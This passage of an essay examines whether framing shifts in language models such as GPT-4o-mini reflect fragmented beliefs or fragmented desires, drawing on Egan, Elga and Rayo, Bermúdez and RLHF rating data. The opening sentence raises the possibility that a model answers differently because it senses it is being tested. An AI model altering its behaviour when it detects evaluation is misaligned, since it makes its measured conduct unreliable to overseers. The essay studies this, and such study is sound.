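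The gap grew from 62 to 79 points on newly invented scenarios, so the model was not just recalling the textbook answer either. The paper suggests that the model may have learned how framing experiments usually turn out and acted accordingly, or may have responded to signs of being tested. In both cases, the name of the experiment gave it information about what kind of answer to give, not about the options.

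## How could fragmented belief explain a framing shift?

People can have a piece of information and still fail to use it. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. The television went dark, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

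A framing shift could have a similar cause. An agent might know that if 400 of 600 people die, 200 are saved, but not use this fact when a question mentions only the deaths. This doesn't require the wording to carry new information, as ordinary updating on it would. Standard theories of belief have trouble describing such an agent because they assume that an agent can use all of its information in every choice.

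### Logical omniscience

Many of these theories describe beliefs in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. The content of the belief that it is raining is the set of all worlds where it is raining. An agent's overall state of belief is the set of worlds that could be the real one as far as the agent can tell, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. This view of content is called coarse-grained because it treats two claims as the same if they are true in exactly the same worlds.

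On this view, anyone who believes a claim also believes everything that follows from it. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so ruling out the worlds where p is false also rules out those where q is false. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*, and people don't have it. Bjerring and Tang (2023) point out in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that students can believe the basic axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them.

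Credences raise the same problem, because the probability axioms require a credence in q at least as high as the credence in p when p entails q. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example in which this leads standard decision theory to the wrong recommendation. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He can reasonably look at it. But an agent whose credences obey the axioms is already certain of every logical truth, including the answer. Looking at the note would take such an agent a little effort and gain nothing, so standard decision theory implies that the agent shouldn't look.

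### Why one set of beliefs and desires cannot produce the shift

Framing shifts are a problem for the same reason. Suppose an agent has one credence function P, one utility function U and coarse-grained beliefs, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. It has to choose between A and B, and A has two equivalent descriptions.

1. Equivalent descriptions are true in exactly the same worlds, so both descriptions of A have the same content.
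2. P assigns credences to sets of worlds. How likely the agent takes each world to be if it chooses A is therefore the same under both descriptions.
3. U assigns a number to each world, and this number doesn't depend on the description either.
4. The expected utility of A is the sum of P(w | A) × U(w) over all worlds w. Every term is the same under both descriptions, so the total is too.
5. B also has a single expected utility, which is higher than A's, lower or equal. The agent therefore can't prefer A under one description and B under the other.

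At most, the agent could break a tie differently each time. If it shows a real framing shift, one of the assumptions must be false. The agent may have different credences or utilities in the two frames, it may not maximize expected utility, or its beliefs may be more fine-grained than sets of worlds.

The simplest way to allow for a framing shift seems to be to make beliefs finer-grained, by assigning credences to sentences and letting equivalent sentences have different credences. Elga and Rayo raise two difficulties for this approach. One is that it needs a further rule about which description of an action should guide a choice. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with the left hand and considers using the ring finger. "Use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right" describe the same action, but they can have different expected values.

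The other difficulty is that some mistakes are too basic to allow. No one who understands the word "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So we might require agents to respect obvious entailments while forgiving them for missing difficult ones. But suppose that A₁ obviously entails A₂, which obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If q is the agent's credence function, then

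q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so the agent also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ. A long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. An agent that respects each step with a single credence function will respect the whole proof, however hard it is to find.

### An atlas instead of a map

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker kept coarse-grained content but gave up the assumption that each agent has a single state of belief. Lewis, for example, used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that they belonged to different fragments, which guided him in different situations. In both fragments the street and railway were parallel, but they ran east–west in one and north–south in the other. Once he put the fragments together,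 he concluded that the street and railway ran northeast–southwest.

If beliefs are a map we steer by, a fragmented agent has an atlas and uses different maps for different purposes, an image Egan takes from Seth Yalcin. Lewis would have found his way sensibly by one map on Nassau Street and by another near the tracks. Egan argues that it wouldn't help to give Lewis a single map with a contradiction on it, because it is hard to say how someone who believed in an impossible street plan would walk around town. A model behaves in much the same way as Lewis if its choices are coherent within each frame but conflict across frames.

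In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't say what the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* is called, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes without hesitating. A high credence that the name was Gretl wouldn't explain why she can't answer the first question, and a low credence wouldn't explain why she answers the second so readily. She can use her knowledge to recognize the name but not to recall it. The answer format of a survey question could make a similar difference.

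### Elga and Rayo's decision theory

Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of choice. They give an agent a family of credence functions, one for each choice condition, and list them in an *access table*. One of their examples is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. Two people are working on it, and both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One fills it in and the other is stuck. This is the access table for the person who is stuck:

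| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

An agent in choice condition c should pick the option with the highest expected utility according to P_c, the credence function for that condition. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory. If it has several, the agent can choose rationally in each condition even when no single set of beliefs would support all of its choices.

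Each credence function in the table obeys the ordinary probability axioms. An agent can still make logical mistakes, because those axioms apply to sets of worlds and don't determine what sentences mean. In some possible worlds, people use the word "and" differently, so that "It is sunny and windy" is true and "It is sunny" is false. An agent that hasn't ruled out those worlds may give the first sentence a higher credence than the second.

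The *local coherence* assumption limits such mistakes. In each choice condition, an agent who understands "and", "or" and "not" must have access to the fact that these words work normally when applied to the sentences it is attending to. In symbols, if O_c is the set of worlds that fit the logical information obvious in condition c, then P_c(O_c) = 1. Anyone attending to both "It is sunny" and "It is windy" must therefore treat "It is sunny and windy" as entailing each of them. But different steps of a long proof can be obvious in different conditions, and then no single credence function has to respect them all.

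Thinking helps because it changes the condition the thinker is in. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson attends to it only as a whole. If he cares only about the money, any credence above 5% makes the bet look worth taking. He thinks it over, attending to one part after another. Each step adds some logical information to every row of his table, until his credence in the sentence is zero and he turns the bet down. Elga and Rayo treat the decision to keep thinking like any other choice. It is rational if its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

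### A program that saves 200 of 600 people

In an invented case, an agent has to choose between two programs for 600 people at risk. It values every life equally, so an outcome's utility is the number of people saved. One program saves 200 people, and the agent reads one of two descriptions of it. The rival program saves 250.

| Description of the program | Credences | Expected number saved | Choice |
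|---|---|---|---|
| "200 of 600 will be saved" | 200 saved: 1 | 200 | The rival |
| "400 of 600 will die" | 200 saved: 0.5; 320 saved: 0.5 | 260 | The program |

Under the second description, the agent doesn't have access to the result of subtracting 400 from 600. It divides its credence equally between 200 and 320 survivors, so it expects 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 320 = 260. That is more than the 250 expected from the rival option, so it makes the opposite choice. Its desire to save as many people as possible is the same in both cases.

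The shift here goes in the opposite direction from the disease problem, where mentioning deaths made the sure program less popular. Fragmented belief could explain a shift in either direction, because an agent without the right number can guess too high or too low. If the agent divided its credence evenly between 200 and 80 survivors, it would expect 140. It would then choose a rival program that saved 150, but only under the second description.

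The agent's credence of 0.5 in 320 survivors is a problem because if 400 of 600 people die, 320 can't survive, as that would make 720 people. No possible world has both 400 deaths and 320 survivors among 600 people, so the agent's credence must go to some other set of worlds. Stalnaker's solution is that the agent doesn't know which fact the sentence "400 of 600 will die" states. In some worlds, people use "400" as a name for the number 280, so the sentence is true when 280 people die and 320 survive. The agent is unsure whether it lives in one of those worlds.

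Ignorance about language is often a natural explanation. In an example from Schwarz's *Logical omniscience*, someone out walking in a T-shirt says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to.

The agent's uncertainty about language affects its choice only if it also makes the agent uncertain about the program. If the agent were certain that 200 people would survive and unsure only whether the word for that number was "200" or "320", it would still expect 200 survivors and still choose the rival. To choose differently, it has to take seriously the possibility that only 280 people will die.

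That seems an odd thing to say about someone who has merely failed to subtract. Elga and Rayo consider a similar objection about Gottlob Frege, a logician whose system turned out to contain a contradiction. Their theory seems to imply that Frege had little confidence in simple facts about his own system. They reply that a low credence in one row of the table does not amount to low confidence. The person stuck on the crossword is confident that "dreamt" is a word, whatever the row for that puzzle contains. People's beliefs depend on everything the whole table disposes them to do. By this standard, the agent in the invented case knows what "400" means, because it would explain it correctly if asked. The credence of 0.5 represents only the information that guided one choice.

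### Do fragments explain behaviour or redescribe it?

If the numbers in a row aren't the agent's beliefs, they may add nothing to a description of its behaviour, as Norby argues in *Against fragmentation*. His example is Magellan, who has inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town and acts on different ones in different situations. A defender of fragments would say that Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby finds no account of what it means for a fragment to be active, except that its beliefs are guiding behaviour, so the explanation amounts to saying that Magellan acts on a belief when he acts on it.

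Norby also doubts that fragments match anything in psychology. Whether we recall something depends on how recently and how often we have recalled it, and on the cues around us. The letters "Sal" may remind us of the name of Oregon's capital when nothing else does. Different cues can bring back memories stored in the same memory system, so fragments wouldn't match the divisions that psychologists have found. Norby argues that if we discovered which cues bring back which beliefs, we could explain Magellan's behaviour without mentioning fragments.

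Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, agree that a table with too many narrow conditions would just be a list of things the agent does. They want conditions narrow enough to capture most of the agent's rational behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically. In one of their examples, Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but can't give her name when he hears the number. If the same were true of his other neighbours, a single row of the table could cover many questions. Elga and Rayo leave open how the brain produces this pattern, just as standard decision theory leaves open how the brain stores credences.

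Egan (2021), who supports fragmentation, worries in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* that we can always find some pairing of information and conditions that fits what an agent does, and that this is even easier if the agent's values can vary too. The best defence is to show that a row predicts more than the choice it was introduced to explain. The second row in the 600-person example predicts that, under the "die" description, the agent will prefer the program to a rival that saves 255 people, but not to one that saves 270. It also predicts similar mistakes with other numbers whenever a description gives only the deaths. If we had to add a new row for each of these choices, Norby would be right that the table only redescribes them.

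### Too much logic in each fragment

Bjerring and Tang object to combining fragments with ignorance about language. Suppose that, in a single fragment, an agent understands some premises, knows that they are true, and knows a rule for drawing conclusions from them. The rule might be that if "A" and "If A, then B" are both true, "B" is true as well. The premises are true and the rule holds in every world in the fragment, so the first conclusion is also true in every world. The same reasoning applies to each later conclusion. The agent therefore knows everything that the rule can prove from these premises, even if the proof takes a thousand steps, so fragmentation confines logical omniscience to each fragment without removing it.

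A defender could reply that no fragment ever contains both the premises and the rule. But then we couldn't expect the agent to make even the simplest inferences, and Elga and Rayo designed their theory to describe agents with basic logical competence. A defender could also reply that agents know only how the rule applies to the particular sentences they are attending to. Bjerring and Tang answer that first-year logic students do learn general rules. They also doubt that attention can be so selective. From S₁ and S₂ we can infer "S₁ and S₂", and from that and S₂ we can infer "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)". If the agent has both original sentences and the rule in mind, it is hard to see why it couldn't infer the last sentence.

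This is a serious problem for a theory of mathematical ignorance. A framing shift is easier to explain, because the agent has to miss only one short step. But Bjerring and Tang's argument limits what it can miss. Suppose the agent, while reading that 400 of 600 will die, has access to the fact that this is more than half of the 600 people. Every world in that row then has at most 299 survivors, so the agent can't give any credence to 320. If it divided its credence equally between 200 and 299, it would expect 249.5 survivors and choose the rival after all. People often have a rough sense of a proportion without having worked out the exact difference, and in this theory that would be enough to prevent the framing shift.

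### The chess player

In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004), Schwarz objected that some failures don't involve missing information. A poor chess player knows the rules and sees where the pieces are. These facts entail that one move is better than another, but he chooses the worse one. The fragmentation account implies that the fragment guiding his choice lacked either the rules or the position of the pieces, but he took both into account.

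A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that strong players can look more moves ahead than weak ones, so skill depends on more than knowing the rules and the position. This is a sensible account of chess, but it doesn't answer the objection to the fragmentation theory. As Schwarz answered, the rules and the position already determine which move is better. If only fragmentation can explain why a player misses a consequence, the player must have failed to combine the rules with the position.

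In his later post, Schwarz describes the chess player's problem as a lack of access rather than ignorance. If a friend explained how the opponent could force checkmate, the player would already know each step. Schwarz thinks fragmentation models are on the right track but too crude. A typical person can combine two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

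*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops an alternative without fragments, in which agents miss consequences because their means of processing information are limited. The paper describes a simple machine that receives two logical formulas and tries to turn one into the other by applying a rule. If it succeeds within a time limit, it reports that the first formula entails the second. Otherwise it stops. The machine might report that S₁ entails S₂ and that S₂ entails S₃, but run out of time when it receives S₁ and S₃. An agent with coherent credences couldn't have this gap, but the machine can have it without several bodies of belief.

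The same paper argues that fragmentation attributes too many beliefs even to Lewis. If he believes within one fragment that Nassau Street runs east–west and is parallel to the railway, he must also believe within that fragment that the railway runs east–west. He should then act, in some situation, as if the railway doesn't run north–south. But he might never do so, because he never drew that conclusion.

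The two views are closer than they appear, because the paper defines access to information as a disposition to make some behaviour depend on that information, under certain conditions and for a certain purpose. Access can therefore vary between choices, much as it does in an access table. The views differ on whether the information behind a single choice has to be logically complete. The objections from Bjerring and Tang and from the chess player suggest that it doesn't.

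Giving up this requirement makes it harder to work out what an agent should choose. With an access table, we can do this by using the credences in each row to calculate expected utilities. The machine stops when it runs out of time, but an agent choosing between two programs has to pick one, and we can't work out which from a processing limit alone. The paper also leaves it to future research to describe how real minds process information.

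A processing limit is also unlikely to explain the 600-person example, since almost any adult can subtract 400 from 600. Someone who gets this wrong probably never thought to subtract, like Egan's friend in the power cut. On either view, though, the agent's mistake is in how it uses its information, and it ranks the outcomes the same way in both frames.

### Fragments in a language model

A language model seems well suited to this kind of explanation. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during ordinary use, and the prompt affects which stored information influences the reply. The prompt therefore acts as a choice condition. Elga and Rayo intend access tables to apply even to creatures with radically different minds, such as aliens. Giving a model an access table wouldn't imply that its parameters are divided into separate compartments.

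Schwarz allows us to attribute fragmented beliefs only if a change of belief can't explain the conflict. Fixed parameters make such a change easier to rule out in a model than in a person, who may learn or forget something between two questions. A researcher can put both versions to the same model in separate conversations, and if the answers differ by more than chance, the prompts must be responsible. Ordinary updating on what each prompt says could still explain the difference.

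Learning also works differently. In Elga and Rayo's theory, a logical fact that Watson works out becomes available in every row of his table. Egan considers this far too demanding for people, and it describes a language model even less well. A model may derive in one conversation that 200 people will survive, but unless some record of this carries over, the next conversation starts from the same parameters as before. Lewis corrected his picture of Princeton once he noticed the conflict, whereas a model can detect a conflict repeatedly and still make the same mistake in later conversations.

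Norby's objection is in some ways more serious for language models. Every prompt is slightly different, so a researcher could give each one its own row and fit any set of answers. To avoid this, the researcher would have to define the conditions in advance, for example as all prompts that mention only deaths, and predict the model's choices on new prompts. Norby also points out that acting on a claim in some situations isn't the same as believing it. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth were gold even though I know it isn't. Language models readily go along with premises, and will even answer as Joe Biden if told to. A row in a model's table may therefore describe what the model accepts for the sake of a conversation rather than what it believes.

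Bjerring and Tang's argument applies to models without change, because it depends only on the nature of possible worlds. In a single reply, a model might correctly explain how to work out the number of survivors and then choose as if it had the wrong number. To describe this, we would need separate rows for explaining and for choosing. Egan expects to need something similar for people, such as a chess player who makes excellent moves while sincerely giving terrible advice. But the more rows we allow within a single reply, the harder it is to answer Norby's objection.

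Processing limits clearly matter for language models too. A model that answers at once must choose its first word within a fixed number of layers of computation, while a model that reasons first can write down intermediate results and use them. Processing limits could therefore explain failures on problems with many steps. They explain the reserve fund case less convincingly, since even small models can subtract $200,000 from $600,000.

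Missing arithmetic of any kind is a doubtful explanation for GPT-4o-mini's choices about the fund and the other scenarios, because its framing shift persisted even when it had opened the cards that described the sure option both ways. If it was attending to both cards, it should have linked the two descriptions in the condition where it made its choice, and the shift should have disappeared. A defender of fragmented belief could reply that a model doesn't always attend to all the text in its prompt, but they would need some evidence besides the choice itself of what the model was attending to.

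## How could fragmented desire explain a framing shift?

If missing information doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's choices about the reserve fund, perhaps the wording changed the model's desires. An agent with fragmented desires has the same information in every frame but ranks the outcomes by a different standard in each, and these rankings don't derive from a single underlying one.

Fragmented belief gives an agent several credence functions and one utility function. Fragmented desire gives it one credence function, P, and several utility functions. In choice condition c, the agent picks the option A with the highest value of

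Σ P(w | A) × U_c(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w.

### Competing desires are not enough

Most agents have conflicting desires, but they can still have a single ranking of their options. Suppose a town must choose between two road schemes. Scheme A would prevent three deaths a year and cost $10 million, and scheme B would prevent one death a year and cost $2 million. An agent that cares about both lives and money could score each scheme by the number of deaths it prevents, minus a fixed penalty for every million dollars it costs.

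| Agent | Heading of the question | Charge per million | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | Either | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Fragmented desires | "Road safety" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | A |
| Fragmented desires | "Budget" | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | B |

The fragmented agent sees the same figures under both headings and cares about lives and money each time. Unlike the other agent, it trades one for the other at a rate that depends on the heading.

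Perhaps this agent has one rate, such as 0.3, and the headings distract it. That would be plausible if it settled on 0.3 whenever it saw both headings together and treated its earlier choices as mistakes. If it kept choosing A under one heading and B under the other, we would have less reason to look for a single ranking. But this test isn't decisive, because a question with both headings could be a third frame with its own standard.

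### Preferences constructed when someone asks

An agent might also have no ranking until someone asks for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build their preferences while answering, using whatever considerations seem relevant. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) connect this work to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 finding that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale.

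For example, someone might go by the chance of winning when choosing between two bets, and by the size of the prize when pricing them. They would choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $80, then name a higher price for the second bet. They know the terms of both bets throughout, so their beliefs needn't change.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from answers that reflect no preference. In one case, a person scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could count as balanced or as evasive, so both scores may reflect something the person cared about. In another case, an annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to think of any standard that would justify all three. Fragmented desire is a plausible explanation only for the first kind of case.

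Khan and colleagues suggest that language models construct their answers in response to how researchers ask. Such models can still produce the orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model that works out each preference on demand will be just as consistent if it uses the same procedure every time. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't store the answer to every multiplication problem, yet its answers never contradict each other. So it matters more whether the frame changes the standard the model applies than whether the model's preferences exist before the question.

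The linear probes could predict utilities before a model had to choose between A and B, which limits this idea. But the model had already read the outcome's wording by then, so gain and loss wording could still have affected its evaluation.

### Can it be rational to value one outcome in two ways?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing shifts are rational, even when the person knows that both descriptions fit the same outcome. In *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, a chapter of his book *Frame It Again*, Bermúdez (2020) calls the preferences involved *quasi-cyclical*. A person has quasi-cyclical preferences if they prefer A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome framed differently.

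His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that to follow Artemis's will is to murder his daughter.

In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) argues that such preferences can be rational. He starts from the claim that people choose between outcomes as they conceive of them, not between bare outcomes. On his account, each way of conceiving an outcome makes one of its values salient and engages the emotions that go with it. Some situations involve several values that a person can't reduce to one or bring together under a wider description. In such a situation, he argues, a rational response can be complex and include valuing the outcome differently under each description.

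This defence isn't meant for the disease problem. Bermúdez thinks that people in the classic experiments typically don't notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, and back down when someone points it out. The defence suits the reserve fund even less, since "preserved" and "lost" don't bring out two important values that an agent might struggle to reconcile.

Critics reply that Agamemnon has conflicting desires but not conflicting preferences. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, develops this reply using another of Bermúdez's examples, Macbeth, who wants to take the throne but also to do his duty to King Duncan. Both sides agree that a frame can affect which desire Macbeth feels. But the critics define a preference as what guides action once a person has considered the conflicting desires together. Macbeth kills Duncan deliberately, so there is good reason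 to think he preferred to. His later remorse could come from the desire he didn't act on, or from a change of mind.

Weisel and Zultan (2022) make the related point that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon faces a terrible but ordinary trade-off, much like the single-standard agent in the road example. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows the two descriptions fit one outcome, which undermines the attempt to restrict his preferences to the outcome as framed.

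Bermúdez answers that some reasons lose their force once a person steps back from the frame that brought them out, so the person can't always turn them into a frame-neutral preference. Dohrn points out that this may show only that those reasons don't influence a frame-neutral preference, so it doesn't show that preferences themselves depend on frames.

The critics' case is weaker for language models in one respect. Macbeth acts only once, so his behaviour supports only one of his two supposed preferences. A language model can take the sure option in one conversation and the gamble in the next, so its choices can support both. But this doesn't make the model's preferences rational in Bermúdez's sense. Agamemnon knows both descriptions and can't reconcile them, while a model that answers in separate conversations may never have compared them.

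### A formal model of framed options

Bermúdez's idea that people rank framed outcomes has a simple counterpart in economics. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study consumers who see some products displayed, recommended, endorsed or labelled. They call these products framed, a narrower use of the word, though they say their results also apply to other kinds of framing. An option x has utility u(x) when it isn't framed and u(x) + v(x) when it is. The boost v(x) is never negative, and the consumer picks the option with the highest total.

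Suppose the sure option has a utility of 4 and the gamble has a utility of 5. If the wording highlights neither, the agent gambles. If the wording highlights the sure option and gives it a boost of 2, its total is 6 and the agent takes the sure option. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's version for choices that vary, the probability of choosing an option is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. The boost then raises the probability of choosing the sure option from 4/9 (44%) to 6/11 (55%).

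Although the theory has adjustable utilities, it can't fit every pattern of choices. In an example from the paper, consumers choose product a 70% of the time when nothing is framed, 45% when only b or only c is framed, and 10% when both are. Framing b alone draws 25% of all consumers away from a, and so does framing c alone. Under the theory, anyone who leaves a when both rivals are framed picks one of them, and would also have left if only that one had been framed. Framing both can therefore draw away at most 50% of consumers, but in the example it draws away 60%. Cheung and Masatlioglu allow the percentages to describe one agent whose choices vary, so researchers could apply the same test to repeated answers from a language model.

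A model that passed would have utilities with a boost, but the boost needn't be a change in desire. Suppose an agent compares a program that saves 200 of 600 people with a rival that saves 225. Under one wording, the agent gives the first program a boost worth 50 lives and chooses it. It may value 200 survivors more highly when it reads that they are "saved", or it may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and expect 250. In both cases u is 200 and v is 50, so the formula can't distinguish them. Cheung and Masatlioglu describe a special case in which all options have the same u, and note that framing could then either break a customer's indifference or provide information.

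### Characters learned in training

Language models may have several standards because, unlike people, they are trained to predict text by many writers. It is easier to predict how a text continues if you can tell what sort of person is writing, so training could leave a model able to play many characters, such as a cautious doctor or a reckless trader, each with its own values. A change in wording might then bring out a different character.

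Models can take on different values when a prompt tells them to. Mazeika and colleagues found that simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had almost unrelated utilities, and Khan and colleagues found that changing the role in the prompt changed the ratings of cover letters. But those prompts named the character. To explain the shift in the reserve fund case this way, we would have to show that the word "lost" can make a model take on a different character by itself.

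A character's name can also be a poor guide to its values. Khan and colleagues prompted five models to answer opinion questions as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from those of real national populations as the populations were from each other. When the researchers used prompts optimized on real answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. Such a character might still have consistent values, just not those of the country it is meant to represent.

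A change of character should affect more of a model's answers than a boost to one option would. Imagine a model that plays either a cautious character, who always takes the sure option, or a bold one, who never does. If the cautious character answers in 90% of runs under gain wording and 30% under loss wording, the model will take the sure option at those same rates. In the runs where the bold character answers, the model should also be bolder on unrelated questions later in the conversation. A boost that applies only to the sure option would not have this effect.

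Even so, finding that the model plays different characters would not settle whether the shift comes from belief or desire. The reckless trader might care less about losses than the cautious doctor, but might also think losses are less likely.

### Ratings that depend on wording

Developers could also teach a model several standards without meaning to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people's judgements depend on wording, an accurate reward model's scores will too.

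Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and compared how each person rated the two prompts in a pair.

| Subject of the prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
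|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people changed their rating of the software prompts by over 30 points, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average hardly changed. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn almost no difference between the wordings. For the reactor prompts, the changes didn't cancel out, so a reward model could learn that one wording is about 15 points worse than the other. A language model trained with it might then respond to the two requests differently.

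This is only suggestive evidence of framing. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. For example, one reactor prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximize power while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Some of the variation may also be unrelated to wording, since the annotator who scored the greetings gave three different ratings to identical text.

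Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale between equivalent prompts. The survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. The average is also hard to reconcile with another result, that only about 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, and they leave open how such inconsistencies affect trained models.

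Raters could also apply different standards because they read the instructions differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Suppose raters mostly reward comfort in replies about grief and accuracy in replies about tax. A model might learn both standards and apply one or the other to a question about an inheritance, depending on how sad the question sounds.

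But a model trained in this way might have only one desire, to give replies that raters approve of, and different beliefs about what they will approve of in each case. Its answers would seem to follow two standards, even though it had a single ranking with approval at the top.

### Wanting something under one description

On the coarse-grained view of content, "200 of the 600 will be saved" and "400 of the 600 will die" express the same proposition, so it is unclear how anyone could want what the first describes without wanting what the second describes.

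Ignorance explains some framing shifts. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, the first when it appears in the evening and the second when it appears in the morning. Someone who thinks they are two bodies might want a photograph of Hesperus but not of Phosphorus. This difference should disappear once they learn the truth, so it comes from their beliefs.

In other cases, the descriptions express different propositions. Artemis could have asked for something else, so there are possible worlds where Agamemnon follows her will and his daughter lives. So he can want to follow Artemis's will and not want to kill his daughter. The coarse-grained view can explain this without fragmented desires.

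The disease problem is harder, because there is no possible world where exactly 200 of the 600 people survive and the other 400 don't die. Both descriptions of the program therefore express the same proposition. If the agent knows this and still values the program differently under each description, the difference has to lie in how it ranks that proposition. Stalnaker's theory of desire allows for this. On his theory, wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, and that disposition can depend on circumstances. An agent might be disposed to bring about the program's outcome when a prompt mentions survivors, and to avoid it when a prompt mentions deaths. Wanting the outcome under one description then means wanting it when reading that description, which helps trigger the desire but isn't part of what the agent wants.

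This account is coherent, but Norby's objection to fragmented belief applies here too. If we can say only that the agent wants the outcome whenever it acts as if it does, we have only redescribed its behaviour. A better explanation would identify the standard that each wording brings out.

The agent may have two simpler attitudes, pleasure that some people will be saved and distress that some will die. These are different propositions, and both follow from either description of the program. If the agent always takes both into account but gives more weight to the survivors when it reads "saved" and to the deaths when it reads "die", its desires are fragmented. If the weights stay the same under both descriptions but the agent fails to use the fact that some people will die when the description says "saved", its beliefs are fragmented. The agent could make the same choices in either case.

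## Can choices alone tell belief from desire?

Even in a simple gamble, a model's choices can leave open whether its beliefs or its desires differ between frames. Suppose a model can take a sure amount it values at 5, or a gamble that pays a prize if it wins and nothing if it loses. The model takes the gamble in frame 1 and refuses it in frame 2. If the model values getting nothing at 0, each row of the table explains both choices.

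| Explanation | Credence × prize, frame 1 | Credence × prize, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs differ | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Desires differ | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Both differ | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

Changing the sure amount doesn't reveal whether the frames alter the model's beliefs or its desires. Under either explanation, if the amount rises to 5.5, the model still gambles in frame 1 and refuses in frame 2. If it rises to 7, the model refuses in both. By trying many amounts, a researcher could establish that the gamble is worth 6 to the model in frame 1 and 4 in frame 2. But each value is a credence multiplied by a utility, and many different pairs of credence and utility give the same product.

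### Betting on both sides

A researcher could add a second gamble that pays the same prize when the first loses. If the beliefs differ, the model in frame 1 gives the first gamble a 40% chance of losing. The second gamble is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the model prefers the first. If the desires differ, the model gives each gamble a 50% chance of winning and values both at 6. Its choice between the two gambles therefore seems to reveal its credence.

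The founders of modern decision theory, among them Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, inferred beliefs from bets in much this way. The method assumes that a prize is worth the same however the event turns out. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes a case where this assumption fails. You want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She thinks one candidate will win, but she considers this such a disaster that she wouldn't care about money afterwards. She therefore bets on someone else, and you wrongly conclude that she expects that person to win.

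The expert's utilities are *state-dependent*, meaning that how much she values an outcome depends on the state of the world in which she gets it. This is common and needn't be irrational. Insurance economists, for example, often assume that how much a person values money depends on their health. In a prompt about a storm, a model might reasonably value relief money more if the town's flood defences fail.

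The desire explanation can fit both gambles if utilities are state-dependent. Suppose the model's credence is 0.5 throughout, but in frame 1 it values the prize at 12 if the first gamble wins and at 8 if that gamble loses. The first gamble is then worth 6 and the second 4, as on the belief explanation. In frame 2, the two values of the prize are swapped.
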